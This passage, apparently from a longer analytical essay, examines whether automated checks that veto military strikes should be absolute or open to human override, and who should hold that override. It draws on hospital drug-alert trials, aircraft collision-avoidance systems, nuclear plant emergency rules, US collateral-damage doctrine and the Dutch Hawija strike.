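Solving for c gives the break-even point, the share of correct vetoes above which a hard veto does better:

c = rB / (rB + wA)

Suppose a forbidden strike is ten times as bad as a lost lawful one (A = 10, B = 1), and people override 20 per cent of correct vetoes and 80 per cent of mistaken ones. The break-even value of c, the share of vetoes that are correct, is then 0.8 / 2.8, or about 0.29. Even though these people are fairly good judges, their overrides do more harm than good unless at least 71 per cent of the machine's vetoes are mistaken.

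These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody knows w or r for strikes, and people will disagree about A and B. The break-even point moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Assumption | A | B | w | r | Break-even c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| People seldom lift a correct veto | 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| People lift correct and mistaken vetoes equally often | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
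| A lost lawful strike is as bad as a forbidden one | 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Put more simply, overrides do more good than harm when more than A / (A + B) of them turn out to be right, which is 91 per cent if A is 10 and B is 1. A force could estimate the share that are right by reviewing only its overrides, without investigating every veto that people left in place. The same threshold applies to a single decision. On these values, the officer should override only if he is more than 91 per cent sure that the veto is mistaken, and a ten-minute-old drone picture of a quiet car park is probably not enough evidence for that.

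The formula overstates the case for overrides in one way and the case for hard vetoes in another. B should include only the loss that remains after the cell has tried its alternatives. If a smaller warhead would do the job, a mistaken veto does little harm, and there is little reason to allow an override. But A and B are averages, and officers will presumably override most often when a lot is at stake, so the lawful strikes they recover may be worth more than the average one.

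Two of the inputs, r and c, also depend on the design. An override counts towards r only if it arrives before the launcher leaves, so a slow procedure can bring r close to zero and turn a soft veto into a hard one. The value of c can fall if the enemy fakes protected signs, or if engineers make the check more sensitive because they know people can override it. Override rates may also drift, so a w measured in the first month might not hold later.

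### What hospitals found when they blocked doctors' orders

Hospitals are the best place to look for real values of these quantities, because prescribing software has been warning and blocking doctors for years and researchers have counted what happened. A hospital "soft stop" only issues an alert, so it is a warning by the definitions used here. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a "hard stop" as an alert that either prevents an action altogether or lets it proceed only with an outside party's override. The second kind is a soft veto, so much of the evidence on hospital "hard stops" concerns strict soft vetoes.

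The most instructive experiment took place at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007. It concerned the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which make patients much more likely to bleed when taken together. Brian Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. When clinicians in the first group tried to order both drugs for a patient, the software blocked the order unless they certified, by what Penn Medicine calls a "deliberately inconvenient method", that the patient needed the combination. The second group kept the existing arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened.

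The block worked, in that clinicians left the drug alone for at least ten minutes after 111 of 194 alerts (57 per cent) in the group that had it, compared with 20 of 148 (14 per cent) in the control group. But the university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients had waited too long for treatment, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm, while Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the system "actually hurt people". The board had initially rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that denying it to the control group would be unethical.

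The trial shows that a strict procedure can halve the overall override rate, from about 86 per cent to 43 per cent. It can't separate w from r in the formula, because the published results don't divide the alerts into correct and mistaken ones. The results also don't include a count of the bleeds that the block prevented, so they can't show whether its benefits justified the four delays. The trial does establish that a block can harm patients even when it can be overridden. About 300 patients a year at Penn's hospitals receive both drugs, some of them for good reason, and a true hard stop would have hurt those patients.

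The reviews since then broadly agree that blocking changes behaviour, but are less clear about whether patients benefit. The newest, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), covers 69 studies of alerts of all kinds. Better prescribing was reported in 58 of them, but in only eight of the 13 randomised trials. Only two of those trials clearly concealed in advance which group each participant would join, and most of the before-and-after studies didn't account for seasonal changes. Only seven of the 69 showed a benefit to patients. Since most of the alerts required some response and the review doesn't compare blocks with warnings, it supports having a check more than it supports any particular override rule.

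A rapid review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality is more relevant. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, which covers work published up to April 2023, discusses the Philadelphia trial alongside a second trial on warfarin. The second trial, reported by Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, dealt with warfarin taken with common painkillers. It compared an alert that clinicians had to answer before going on with an ordinary passive one. Requiring an answer had no detectable effect, whereas the near-hard stop in the Philadelphia trial had a large one. Bongiovanni (2023) describes a similar result with a "hard stop" that forced doctors to choose whether or not to order a painkiller. Doctors ordered it for 22 per cent of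 patients both with and without the stop. These results suggest that requiring a response does not have the same effect as blocking an order.

Powers and colleagues looked at studies of hard stops. The hard stop did better in three of the four studies that compared it with a soft one, but eleven studies reported unintended consequences, including delays to care. In one study, according to HealthITAnalytics, staff probably accepted the hard stops because there were so few of them. That seems relevant to a strike cell, where staff would probably accept a check that blocks one strike in fifty more readily than one that blocks one in three.

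Hospital data also give a rough idea of c. The agency's rapid review cites an earlier survey in which the share of relevant alerts ranged from 8 to 83 per cent, with most results between 20 and 40. The share was highest when the software took account of patient details such as lab results and other illnesses. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7 per cent) in one emergency department clinically relevant, but the researchers had deliberately picked drugs whose alerts doctors often ignored.

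If strike checks were that unreliable, the starting case above would favour a soft veto, or a better check. There's no strong reason to expect the same figures, since a missile launcher beside a clinic is rarer than a drug interaction and a force can investigate it more closely. The finding about lab results probably applies to strikes too, so a check that uses this morning's imagery should be right more often than one that uses only a register.

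The figures on overriding are less encouraging. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that doctors overrode 78 per cent of 4,120 alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys. Reviewers examined 289 of those overrides and judged 29 per cent appropriate. If that sample is typical, doctors rightly overrode about 23 of every 100 alerts, wrongly overrode 55 and left 22 in place. Even if all 22 were correct, doctors overrode 55 of 77 correct alerts, which makes w at least 0.7. At that rate, allowing overrides would be worthwhile only if blocking a good order did more than twice as much harm as letting a bad one through.

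Other kinds of alert look much better. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review from 2020, found that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29 to 100 per cent across studies, and was highest for drug allergies. In one of the studies it reviewed, patients suffered actual or potential drug harm after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Wrong overrides therefore do damage, but most are harmless. The officer who wrongly fires beside the clinic may also do no harm, and so conclude that the check was wrong.

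The comparison with medicine has limits. A doctor usually knows the patient, can phone a pharmacist, and has no adversary trying to trigger the alert. The same patient would suffer from a bad order or from a blocked good one, so the doctor has every reason to weigh the two fairly. In a strike, a wrong override harms the people in the clinic, while the officer's own side gets most of the benefit of a right one. That difference should raise w, but any estimate of how much would be a guess.

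### Aircraft that take over from the pilot

Pilots do suffer the consequences of their own mistakes, and the US Air Force lets them use the controls to override its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The system, which the Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014, compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is about to happen, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. Its designers' goals, in order of priority, were to do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way and avoid collisions.

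Because of that ranking, the system waits until the last moment, when almost any conscious pilot would already have pulled up. A pilot who hasn't is probably disoriented or has blacked out under high acceleration. The interventions are so rare and nearly always correct, and the pilots who most need them are in no state to override them. This suggests that if engineers can get c close to 1, it hardly matters to the officers whether the veto is hard or soft, because they'll seldom want to lift it.

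An F-16 pilot who wrongly overrides the automatic ground-collision avoidance system may die within seconds, which deters frivolous overrides better than any paperwork. An officer in a strike cell faces no comparable risk. The F-16 system also acts in place of the pilot, whereas a machine veto blocks what a person has ordered. Its terrain maps stay accurate much longer than a register of clinics.

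Civil aviation has not settled on one answer. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners normally refuse to exceed set limits on bank angle and load, however hard the pilot pulls, while Boeing's let the pilot exceed similar limits by using more force. Both companies' airliners have very good safety records. When engineers can calculate limits and test them for years, whether a pilot can override them may matter less than how good the limits are. Proportionality can't be calculated and tested that way, so the aviation record offers little reassurance about this harder half of the targeting problem.

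### When a machine disagrees about using force

A few experiments test how people decide whether to use lethal force when a machine disagrees with them. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) put participants in a simulated drone operation. Participants saw brief, ambiguous images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion before deciding whether to fire. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants changed their minds in most cases when it did, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from chance.

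This suggests that people might leave many mistaken vetoes in place, so r would be low. It doesn't follow that w would be low too. The robot's opinion carried no information, so the experiment couldn't show whether people defer more readily to a machine when it's right. If they defer equally often either way, r equals w and the third row of the table applies. Overrides would then do more good than harm only if more than nine in ten vetoes were mistaken. The participants also weren't a military sample, the robot gave its view but blocked nothing, and nobody was pressing them to hurry.

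Other experiments found less deference, though in different tasks. Shany and Shereshevsky summarise several of them and call the matter an open question. In one, members of the public identifying objects from surveillance trusted a highly trained human over a highly trained AI, but a poorly trained AI over a poorly trained human. In another, national security experts were less willing to start military action if an AI had done the intelligence analysis. Their caution may not carry over to a veto, since someone unwilling to fire on an AI's judgement might also be unwilling to hold fire on it.

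*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) reports a related survey about blame. Respondents read about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child. In different versions, a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone either launched the strike or cancelled it. More than 80 per cent of the respondents who were comfortable judging the machines thought the agent should launch, whether it was a human or a machine. But they blamed a human pilot more for cancelling than for launching, and this difference was smaller for the machines. They seem to have seen the human as part of a chain of command that had approved the strike, which justified launching it and made cancelling it look like disobedience.

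If officers expect that sort of reaction, a soft veto puts them in an awkward position, because someone can ask why they didn't restart the strike the machine stopped. A hard veto spares them that question. These were survey answers about an invented case, and a commander's superiors may assign blame differently from outsiders. The answers still give some support to the argument from pressure, which otherwise rests mostly on common sense.

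### A hard veto for a few rules and a soft one for the rest

A single rule for every veto therefore looks like a poor choice. The obvious alternative is to make vetoes absolute for a few clear prohibitions and open to override for judgments of proportionality.

Galliott and Scholz supply most of the case for making the veto absolute for some targets. Their list of things a weapon must never hit is short enough for engineers to hard-code, and the machine only has to recognise those things. Proportionality, however, requires weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, and there is no agreed way to do that.

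An invented example shows what a force might gain. Of 100 vetoes, 20 come from clear prohibitions, and 19 of these are correct. The other 80 come from proportionality estimates, and only 16 of these are correct. The values of A, B, w and r are the same as before.

| Design | Lawful strikes recovered | Forbidden strikes let through | Net result against all-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every veto hard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
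| Every veto soft | 52 | 7 | −18 |
| Mixed | about 51 | about 3 | about +19 |

Making every veto open to override is worse than making every veto absolute. A mixed design, with absolute vetoes for clear prohibitions and overridable ones for proportionality, beats both because refusing overrides on the clear prohibitions gives up almost nothing. This result depends on the machine's proportionality check being wrong four times out of five. If it were right half the time, making every veto absolute would be best. Officers under pressure may also judge proportionality worse than anything else, in which case the mixed design gives them discretion where they are most often wrong.

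Even clear prohibitions can have exceptions. A hospital can lose its legal protection if fighters use it for acts harmful to the enemy, normally after they ignore a warning. An absolute veto on striking hospitals would then block a lawful strike. The force could avoid this by removing the hospital from the protected list before the operation, so that nobody has to override the veto during it. Surrender is a better candidate for an absolute veto because the law has no comparable exception for a person who has genuinely surrendered, although genuine surrender may be hard to tell from fake on camera.

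In the launcher case, whether the hard veto applies depends on its wording, because nobody is aiming at the clinic. If it covers only strikes aimed at a medical site, it doesn't apply, and the officer faces a soft veto over proportionality. If it covers any strike whose blast would reach a medical site, an enemy who learns of the rule will park beside clinics to use them as shields. The original design has this problem to some extent, since the weapon aborts when a protected object appears unexpectedly anywhere in the target area. Limiting the hard veto to what the weapon is aimed at, and leaving proximity to the soft veto, would avoid most of the problem.

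Hospitals again have something similar. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examines a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan that separates drug pairs doctors must not combine from pairs they should usually avoid. The idea of grading a block by the seriousness of the prohibition is at least familiar enough for ordinary clinicians to work with.

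A veto that people can clear by meeting a set condition may be more useful than one that is absolute or open to override. One study in the agency's review concerned a hard stop that prevented doctors from ordering chemotherapy until they had screened the patient for hepatitis B, which the treatment can reactivate. Doctors screened 99 per cent of patients with the stop in place, against 40 per cent without it, and fewer patients had severe flare-ups of liver disease. Nobody needed to override the stop, because a doctor could clear it by ordering a test.

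A strike check could work the same way. It would block the launcher strike until a sensor had looked at the clinic within, say, the past five minutes, then rerun the blast and occupancy estimate with the new image. Nobody could waive this requirement, but the officer could meet it by sending a drone, which might take three of his twelve minutes. If the clinic is empty, the check passes and no override is necessary. If someone is standing in the doorway, the officer has learned something he would want to know. The rule fails when no drone is in range or the enemy is jamming the feed, and the force must again choose between losing the launcher and overriding the check.

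To help decide which rules belong in which half, a force could run the check silently for a few months, recording what it would have blocked while strikes went ahead under the existing procedure. Investigators could then work out how many of those blocks would have been correct. That would measure c for each rule before anyone's life depended on the veto. It wouldn't measure w or r, because nobody would be overriding anything, and people may behave quite differently once the machine can stop them.

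## Who should be able to override, and at what level of command?

If a force makes its machines' vetoes absolute only for a few clear prohibitions, someone must have the authority to override the rest. No armed force appears to have published a rule on who that should be. But armed forces have long had to decide how senior an officer must be to approve a strike that will probably kill civilians, and they mostly require a higher rank when they expect more harm.

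### How expected harm sets who approves a strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the American system in detail. The current edition dates from July 2024, according to a training syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026), so some details may have changed.

Each of the five levels of the estimate gives a result of "low" or "high". A low result ends the analysis, and the strike can go ahead with whatever restrictions the analyst assumed, such as a particular fuze. After a high result, the analyst moves on to the next level. A strike rated low can still involve some harm. At the first three levels, the rating means that people standing unprotected outside the hazard area have less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound.

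At the fifth level, a strike whose expected deaths exceed the civilian casualty threshold becomes "5-High". Its target is then considered "sensitive" and goes to a separate review, which can send the decision as high as the defense secretary or the president. A target can also be sensitive because of the likely political consequences or because the blast would cross a border.

The president or the defense secretary normally sets the threshold for each operation and decides who may approve what. If they don't, the combatant commander, who runs US forces across a region, may set one. France has published its own doctrine on estimating collateral damage, CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), so the general approach isn't unique to the United States.

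US doctrine dropped the threshold in 2018, according to Defense Daily. The article quotes Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch as saying that without one there is no "forcing mechanism" to make commanders discuss how many deaths are acceptable. Rules of engagement can still reserve riskier strikes for more senior officers.

When a strike exceeds the threshold, the decision moves to someone else, who can approve it. Defense Daily reports that Lloyd Austin, who later became defense secretary, had a reputation for giving leeway to field commanders who wanted to carry out strikes that exceeded their threshold. That is close to an override by a higher echelon, though it overrides a numerical limit rather than a machine's veto.

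The 2015 instruction also warns that commanders should not use the estimate as "the sole justification to impede or delay fires on a legal military target". A veto based on the estimate alone would do that. A force that wanted such a veto would have to rewrite the warning or argue that the veto only sends the decision to an officer with enough authority to make it, though even that causes some delay.

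### A rule that matches the override to the harm

Existing practice suggests one possible rule, that an override should need approval from at least the level of command that could have approved the strike if everyone had known the predicted harm at the start.

Suppose, using invented limits, that a brigade may approve strikes with up to 2 expected civilian deaths, a division may approve up to 10, and anything higher goes to the theatre commander. The brigade approved the strike on the launcher because it expected no deaths. The check then predicts that the blast will kill 12 people in the clinic. If an analyst had predicted 12 deaths an hour earlier, the request would have gone to the theatre commander. If the brigade can lift the veto by itself, its mistaken estimate lets it approve a strike that its superiors had reserved for a higher command.

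It is hard to choose whose prediction of harm should determine when the rule sends an override to theatre command. If the officer's prediction counts, the rule never applies, because an officer who wants to override this kind of veto thinks the machine has overstated the harm. If the machine's prediction counts, every false alarm about the clinic goes to theatre command, and the launcher drives away while commanders there decide.

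A compromise is to weight the harm by its probability. If the check gives a 70 per cent chance that the clinic is occupied, and 12 people would be inside, the expected harm is 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 deaths and the decision belongs to the division. If a new drone picture cuts the chance to 10 per cent, the expected harm falls to 1.2 deaths and the brigade can decide. The probability has to come from the check or a fresh observation, because the rule would again fail to constrain the officer if he could supply the figure from his own confidence. An average also treats a 10 per cent chance of killing 12 people like the near-certain death of one, so a cautious force might send any strike with a bad enough worst case to the division anyway.

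The Dutch bombing of Hawija, Iraq, shows a weakness in tying the rank needed for an override to the official estimate of civilian harm. In 2015, Dutch F-16s hit a factory where Islamic State made car bombs. The factory held far more explosives than the Dutch expected, and a secondary explosion killed at least 70 civilians, according to NL Times. The American estimation method leaves out secondary explosions because nobody can predict them consistently, and the 2015 instruction tells commanders to keep that risk in mind. The rank required for an override would therefore have depended on a number that left out most of the harm. A machine check using the same tables might not have blocked the strike at all.

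The matching rule ensures that somebody senior enough makes the decision, but that person may well accept the risk, as happened at Hawija. *Defence ministry was aware Hawija bombing was risky* (DutchNews.nl, 2020) describes documents showing that military chiefs went ahead even though staff had told them that the impact could exceed the official estimate. The chiefs judged that the extra harm would not be excessive relative to the expected advantage.

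The rule doesn't help when the veto isn't about how much harm the strike would do. If the software classifies the target as an ambulance, no level of command could have approved the strike, because nobody may attack an ambulance that is doing its job. The dispute is about what the vehicle is, and a general sees the same picture as a captain. This gap is large, since most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets, according to a footnote in the 2015 instruction. For those vetoes, a second look at the target matters more than having someone more senior take responsibility.

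The rules also need an exception for self-defence. The instruction states that the estimation method doesn't limit a commander's right to defend troops under attack, and a veto built on the method shouldn't either.

### Three minutes, nine minutes and twenty-five

Suppose a decision takes 3 minutes at brigade, 9 at division and 25 at theatre, counting from the veto. These times are invented too. The launcher will be gone in 12 minutes.

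Theatre would take too long to respond, so a soft veto that only theatre can lift is in effect a hard veto for any target like this one. Asking division leaves 3 minutes for the missile to launch and arrive, which might be enough. But if the brigade spends its 3 minutes deliberating before it calls division, the 12 minutes are gone. The veto message should therefore name the right echelon, and the system should open a line to it immediately.

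The brigade can send its drone to look at the clinic while the division considers the request. If the picture that arrives 3 minutes later doesn't clear the veto by itself, the division has 6 minutes left and better information than it had at the start.

A higher echelon takes longer to decide but may make fewer mistakes. The arithmetic used to compare hard and soft vetoes can show how these trade off. Suppose the brigade lifts 80 per cent of mistaken vetoes and 30 per cent of correct ones. The division is more careful and lifts only 15 per cent of correct vetoes, but it answers in time for only half of the mistaken ones. As before, letting a forbidden strike through counts as ten times as bad as losing a lawful one. The table gives the net benefit of allowing overrides, in lawful strikes per 100 vetoes.

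| Override holder | If 10% of vetoes are correct | If 20% are correct | If 30% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade | +42 | +4 | −34 |
| Division | +30 | +10 | −10 |
| Theatre (always too late) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The authority to override should move up the chain of command as the machine improves. If the machine's check is poor, the brigade should hold the override, and if it is somewhat better, the division should. Once 30 per cent of vetoes are correct, neither should hold it, and the force does best with a veto that nobody can lift in time.

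The weakest assumption here is that a division makes half as many wrong overrides as a brigade. It seems plausible because the division's staff are further from the officer who wants the launcher destroyed, but they also know less, and no published figures compare the two. If the division lifted 30 per cent of correct vetoes, as the brigade does, the brigade would do better in every column because the division is slower.

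A theatre commander can avoid delays by delegating in advance. Before the operation starts, the order might let the division decide on strikes against mobile launchers with up to 20 expected deaths, in a named area and for the next 48 hours. The theatre commander thus sets the acceptable risk, leaving the division to judge the facts of each strike. Commanders already delegate approval in much this way. But if the delegation is too generous, the lowest level could lift every veto, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

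### Who could hold the override

The rules need to specify a role as well as an echelon, because a division contains commanders, watch officers and lawyers, and the override could also go to somebody outside the division. A good override holder would know the scene, decide quickly, have little to gain from the strike and be free to refuse, but nobody has all four qualities.

| Possible holder | Knowledge of the scene | Speed | Stake in the mission | Independence |
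|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Good within the sensor's view | Seconds | High | Low |
| Commander on the scene (here, at brigade) | Good | About 3 minutes | High | Low, particularly after ordering the strike |
| Next echelon up | Mostly second-hand | About 9 minutes | Medium | Medium |
| Legal adviser | Weak on facts, strong on law | Under a minute if already in the cell | Low to medium | Depends on who controls the lawyer's career |
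| Officer outside the chain of command | Poor without separate sources | Depends on staffing | Low | High on paper |
| Political authority | Very poor | 25 minutes or more | High, but in the war as a whole | High towards the unit |

Letting the operator override the veto is the fastest option and probably the worst. He may have the best view of the clinic, but he is usually the most junior person involved and the easiest to pressure. His knowledge is more useful as evidence for someone else's decision.

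Armed forces already trust people close to the target to make quick judgments. When there is no time for a formal estimate, a forward observer, an aircrew or a controller who directs aircraft from the ground can make what the 2015 instruction calls a field estimate, usually by voice. The instruction describes this as a "degraded mode" that carries more risk. It calls for a certified analyst in the approval chain and normally rules out the more refined techniques of the fourth level. An override held on the scene could similarly allow speed in exchange for narrower powers, for example by covering only small warheads or low expected harm.

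### What nuclear plants allow in an emergency

American nuclear plants have a written rule for a similar kind of override. A plant's licence and technical specifications set limits that its staff must obey. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a federal regulation, the plant may take reasonable action that departs from those limits in an emergency, if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no adequate alternative within the rules is immediately apparent. Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone acts. The plant must also report such events at once to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which writes these rules.

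The senior operator, who supervises the reactor's controls, is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure from a licence condition or technical specification. Under the NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft that became final that October, the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available. Those staff need not hold an operator's licence or get the senior operator's agreement. Some plants had adopted an industry template that required the emergency director to get the senior operator's approval, and the NRC replied that plants could do this but didn't have to. Rules for newer reactor designs, in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, keep almost the same wording.

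A strike cell could borrow two features of this rule. It sets a minimum level of authority for an override instead of naming a single post, so the plant never has to wait for one person who may be asleep. It also requires staff to look for an alternative within the rules, which for the launcher means trying the smaller warhead or the shifted aim point before anyone asks for an override. Its weakness is that the decision can pass from a qualified person to an unqualified superior. A general who has never seen how the check produces its 70 per cent might decide worse than a trained major.

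The comparison fails because the two overrides differ in whom they protect. The plant's staff break a safety rule to protect the same public that the rule protects, and they would be among the first to suffer from a mistake. The officer with the launcher wants to protect someone else by lifting a rule that protects the people in the clinic.

A separate paragraph of the regulation, 50.54(dd), comes closer to his position. It allows a plant to depart from its licence in a national security emergency, but only to meet objectives that the national command authority has designated through the NRC. The people on the spot can recognise a threat to public safety themselves, but someone above them has to say what national security requires. By analogy, a commander on the scene could override a veto to save troops under fire, but would need a decision from higher up, made at the time or in advance,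 to override it for military advantage.

When there is no emergency, a nuclear plant cannot set aside a limit on its own authority. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes how the regulator decides whether to hold off enforcing a limit that would, for instance, force a needless shutdown. Similarly, there is no good reason to let the brigade lift the veto on a strike planned days ahead.

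### Red cards and the officer outside the chain

Coalitions already have officers outside the main chain of command who can refuse a strike. Each country that contributes aircraft usually appoints a red card holder, who can withhold those aircraft from a target. Utrecht University describes the holder's job as making sure the coalition respects the national mandate, with help from a team of legal and intelligence experts. The team asks whether the strike is allowed, whether it is wanted and whether it is possible with the weapons available.

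A red card lets a country stop its own forces from carrying out a coalition strike. It can't force a strike to go ahead, and the coalition may still send another country's aircraft. A machine veto could be bypassed in a similar way. If a brigade's software blocks a strike and a neighbouring unit has no such check, the brigade's officer can ask that unit to fire. Whoever holds the override should have to approve that request too.

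At Hawija, the Dutch red card holder had the formal power to refuse the strike but did not use it. A committee led by Winnie Sorgdrager investigated why the strike had killed civilians and delivered its report in January 2025 (Netherlands Ministry of Defence, 2025). According to Just Security, the committee found that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the target, could not verify what the Americans told them, and had no military lawyer there to advise the red card holder. He therefore had almost no basis for a refusal.

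The same would happen to an outside officer who held the override for a machine veto. If he sees only the brigade's request and intelligence, he will usually agree with the brigade, and his independence won't justify the delay. To justify it, he would need his own feed of the clinic and staff who can read it.

### Lawyers who bind and lawyers who advise

A military lawyer is an obvious candidate, having legal training and less of a stake in the launcher. Lawyers' current power varies by country. In the US armed forces, lawyers advise and the commander decides, although a commander who ignores the advice takes a considerable personal risk. Israeli officials describe the legal opinions of the Military Advocate General's Corps as binding on commanders, and its lawyers answer to the Military Advocate General, not to the officers they advise.

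The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a binding "no" stops the commander but a "yes" doesn't oblige him to fire. Even in the Israeli system, then, the lawyer holds something like a second veto and cannot order a strike. Binding advice also protects people only where a lawyer reviews the strike. If lawyers approve a whole category of targets in advance, later strikes within that category may go ahead without a legal opinion on the particular building.

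How quickly a lawyer has to review a strike depends on where in the command the lawyer works. In a scenario in The Cove, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that a partner's AI has recommended, and the legal officer gets 30 of them. The article proposes a script of five questions for those 30 seconds, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence that doesn't come from the AI. Older practice allowed much more time. *Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell* is Montgomery's account of serving as the legal member of the group that reviewed all fixed targets during the 1999 Kosovo campaign. Fixed targets such as bridges don't move, so the group could take longer to review them.

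The bigger objection is that the launcher case is a dispute about facts, and a lawyer has no special way of knowing whether the nurses have left. A lawyer seems much better placed to refuse an override than to grant one, for example by noticing that the officer has taken "we have seen nobody" to mean "nobody is there".

Politicians are the least suitable people to override a veto of a single strike. A minister would know almost nothing about the clinic and would take too long to find out. But ministers and presidents already set the thresholds, and deciding how many civilian deaths can be justified by capturing or destroying a launcher is partly political. They should approve the limits and the delegations of authority before the operation.

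### May the officer who gave the order lift the veto?

The matching rule doesn't settle whether the officer who ordered the strike should be able to override the veto himself. If the expected harm falls within the brigade's limit, he has enough rank to do so, and he knows more about the situation than anyone else. Sending the question to a colleague who has to ask him for all the facts may do little except add delay.

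The problem with letting the officer who ordered the strike override the veto is that he has already judged the evidence and concluded that the clinic was empty. Unless he has learned something since, an override only repeats that judgment. If he has, he can usually add the new information to the check and run it again instead of overriding it. The case for letting him override is therefore strongest when the check can't use what he knows. For example, a phone call from the clinic's director to a liaison officer might be excellent evidence that no sensor feed can carry.

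Even then, he has a motive to hear the call the way he wants to. Any ban on lifting the machine's veto of his own strike would also have to stop him from editing the clinic's database entry.

The Dutch changed their own arrangement for roughly these reasons. NL Times reported in 2023 that one commanding officer, not two, had authorised the Hawija strike. Kajsa Ollongren, then defence minister, told parliament that the commander of the Dutch detachment had worked closely with a soldier in Qatar who supported the red card task. In 2018, NL Times reported, the Dutch split the work between people in Jordan who carried out the strikes and a red card holder in Qatar. This was an administrative change after a disaster, and there is no public evidence on whether later red card holders refused more strikes.

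A reasonable default is that the officer who gave the order can't lift the veto unless troops are under attack, but another officer of sufficient rank at the same headquarters can. Consulting the second officer adds perhaps a minute if that officer is already in the room. Whether both officers should have to agree depends on how well paired approvals work in practice.

### When the link to headquarters fails

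If only the division can override the veto, the two simple rules for when the brigade can't reach the division both create problems. If the veto stands until the link returns, an enemy can protect every launcher beside a clinic by jamming the radio. If the power to override passes automatically to the brigade, the brigade gains authority whenever its communications fail, and a frustrated officer has a reason not to try the second radio.

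Armed forces already plan for lost contact by giving mission-type orders, which tell a subordinate what to achieve and leave the method open. Kimmelman and Cantrell argue in *Macro-Management in the Air Component* that air forces should use such orders in sustained operations, not only as a contingency. An override rule could follow the same model. The order for the operation would state that if the brigade cannot make contact on two named channels, it may lift vetoes up to a stated level of harm, for a stated type of target, until contact returns. Vetoes outside those limits would stand.

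Losing communications often weakens the case for local control. The brigade should have the power to override because it can see the clinic, but jamming that cuts off the division may also cut off the drone. An officer who has lost both can rely only on his memory of the scene ten minutes earlier. The delegated power should therefore require a live view, from a drone or from a soldier with binoculars, except in self-defence, because a platoon under fire can't wait for one.

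### Is the final approval too late to matter?

Several writers think that who may override is the wrong question to focus on. Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that a late human override is the least reliable way to fix an algorithm's errors. His example is a report that links a threat to a white van. A soldier who sees a white van has to judge from its movements and timing whether it's dangerous. Santoro argues that engineers can build those cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide the soldier, and that a tired person with seconds to decide won't do better than the model when the situation is too new for it. He thinks commanders should settle beforehand, in doctrine, how to weigh a missed threat against a dead civilian, and that operators should watch for signs that the whole system is failing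 rather than intervene in individual decisions.

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University discuss earlier automated decisions in the Breaking Defense article *Synthesized Command & Control*. They say that by the time an AI asks a person to approve or veto a strike, automated choices about where to send forces and which targets come first have already narrowed the options. They propose writing the commander's intent into the software as weights that would preserve slow-changing things, such as policy limits, and strengthen or damp quick reactions according to the circumstances. They report no test of the scheme, and it is hard to see how a commander would check that the weights matched what he meant.

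Two recent cases support their view, since in both the error entered long before the approval stage. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recounts a CNN report that during the Iran war the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an "entirely false" intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI's help. Keating also writes that outdated data probably caused the strike on the Iranian school, and that Palantir has since upgraded its Maven targeting system to recheck the underlying intelligence before making recommendations.

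This criticism is right about where most errors start, and in one way it supports machine vetoes. Santoro objects to late overrides and wants humans to decide in advance what risk is acceptable and build that decision into the system, which is what a veto does. But his argument applies to an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". No designer could have known that the clinic's staff left at ten past two, so an officer who has just learned it from a source the check can't read has information the system lacks. Santoro is probably right that an override based only on a feeling about the clinic would do more harm than good.

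The ship example is also less one-sided than it first appears. Military planes were already in the air when somebody discovered the mistake, so a very late correction may have prevented a confrontation between nuclear powers. Nobody has publicly explained how the mistake was discovered. But the correction halted military action, which is easier to defend than overriding a veto.

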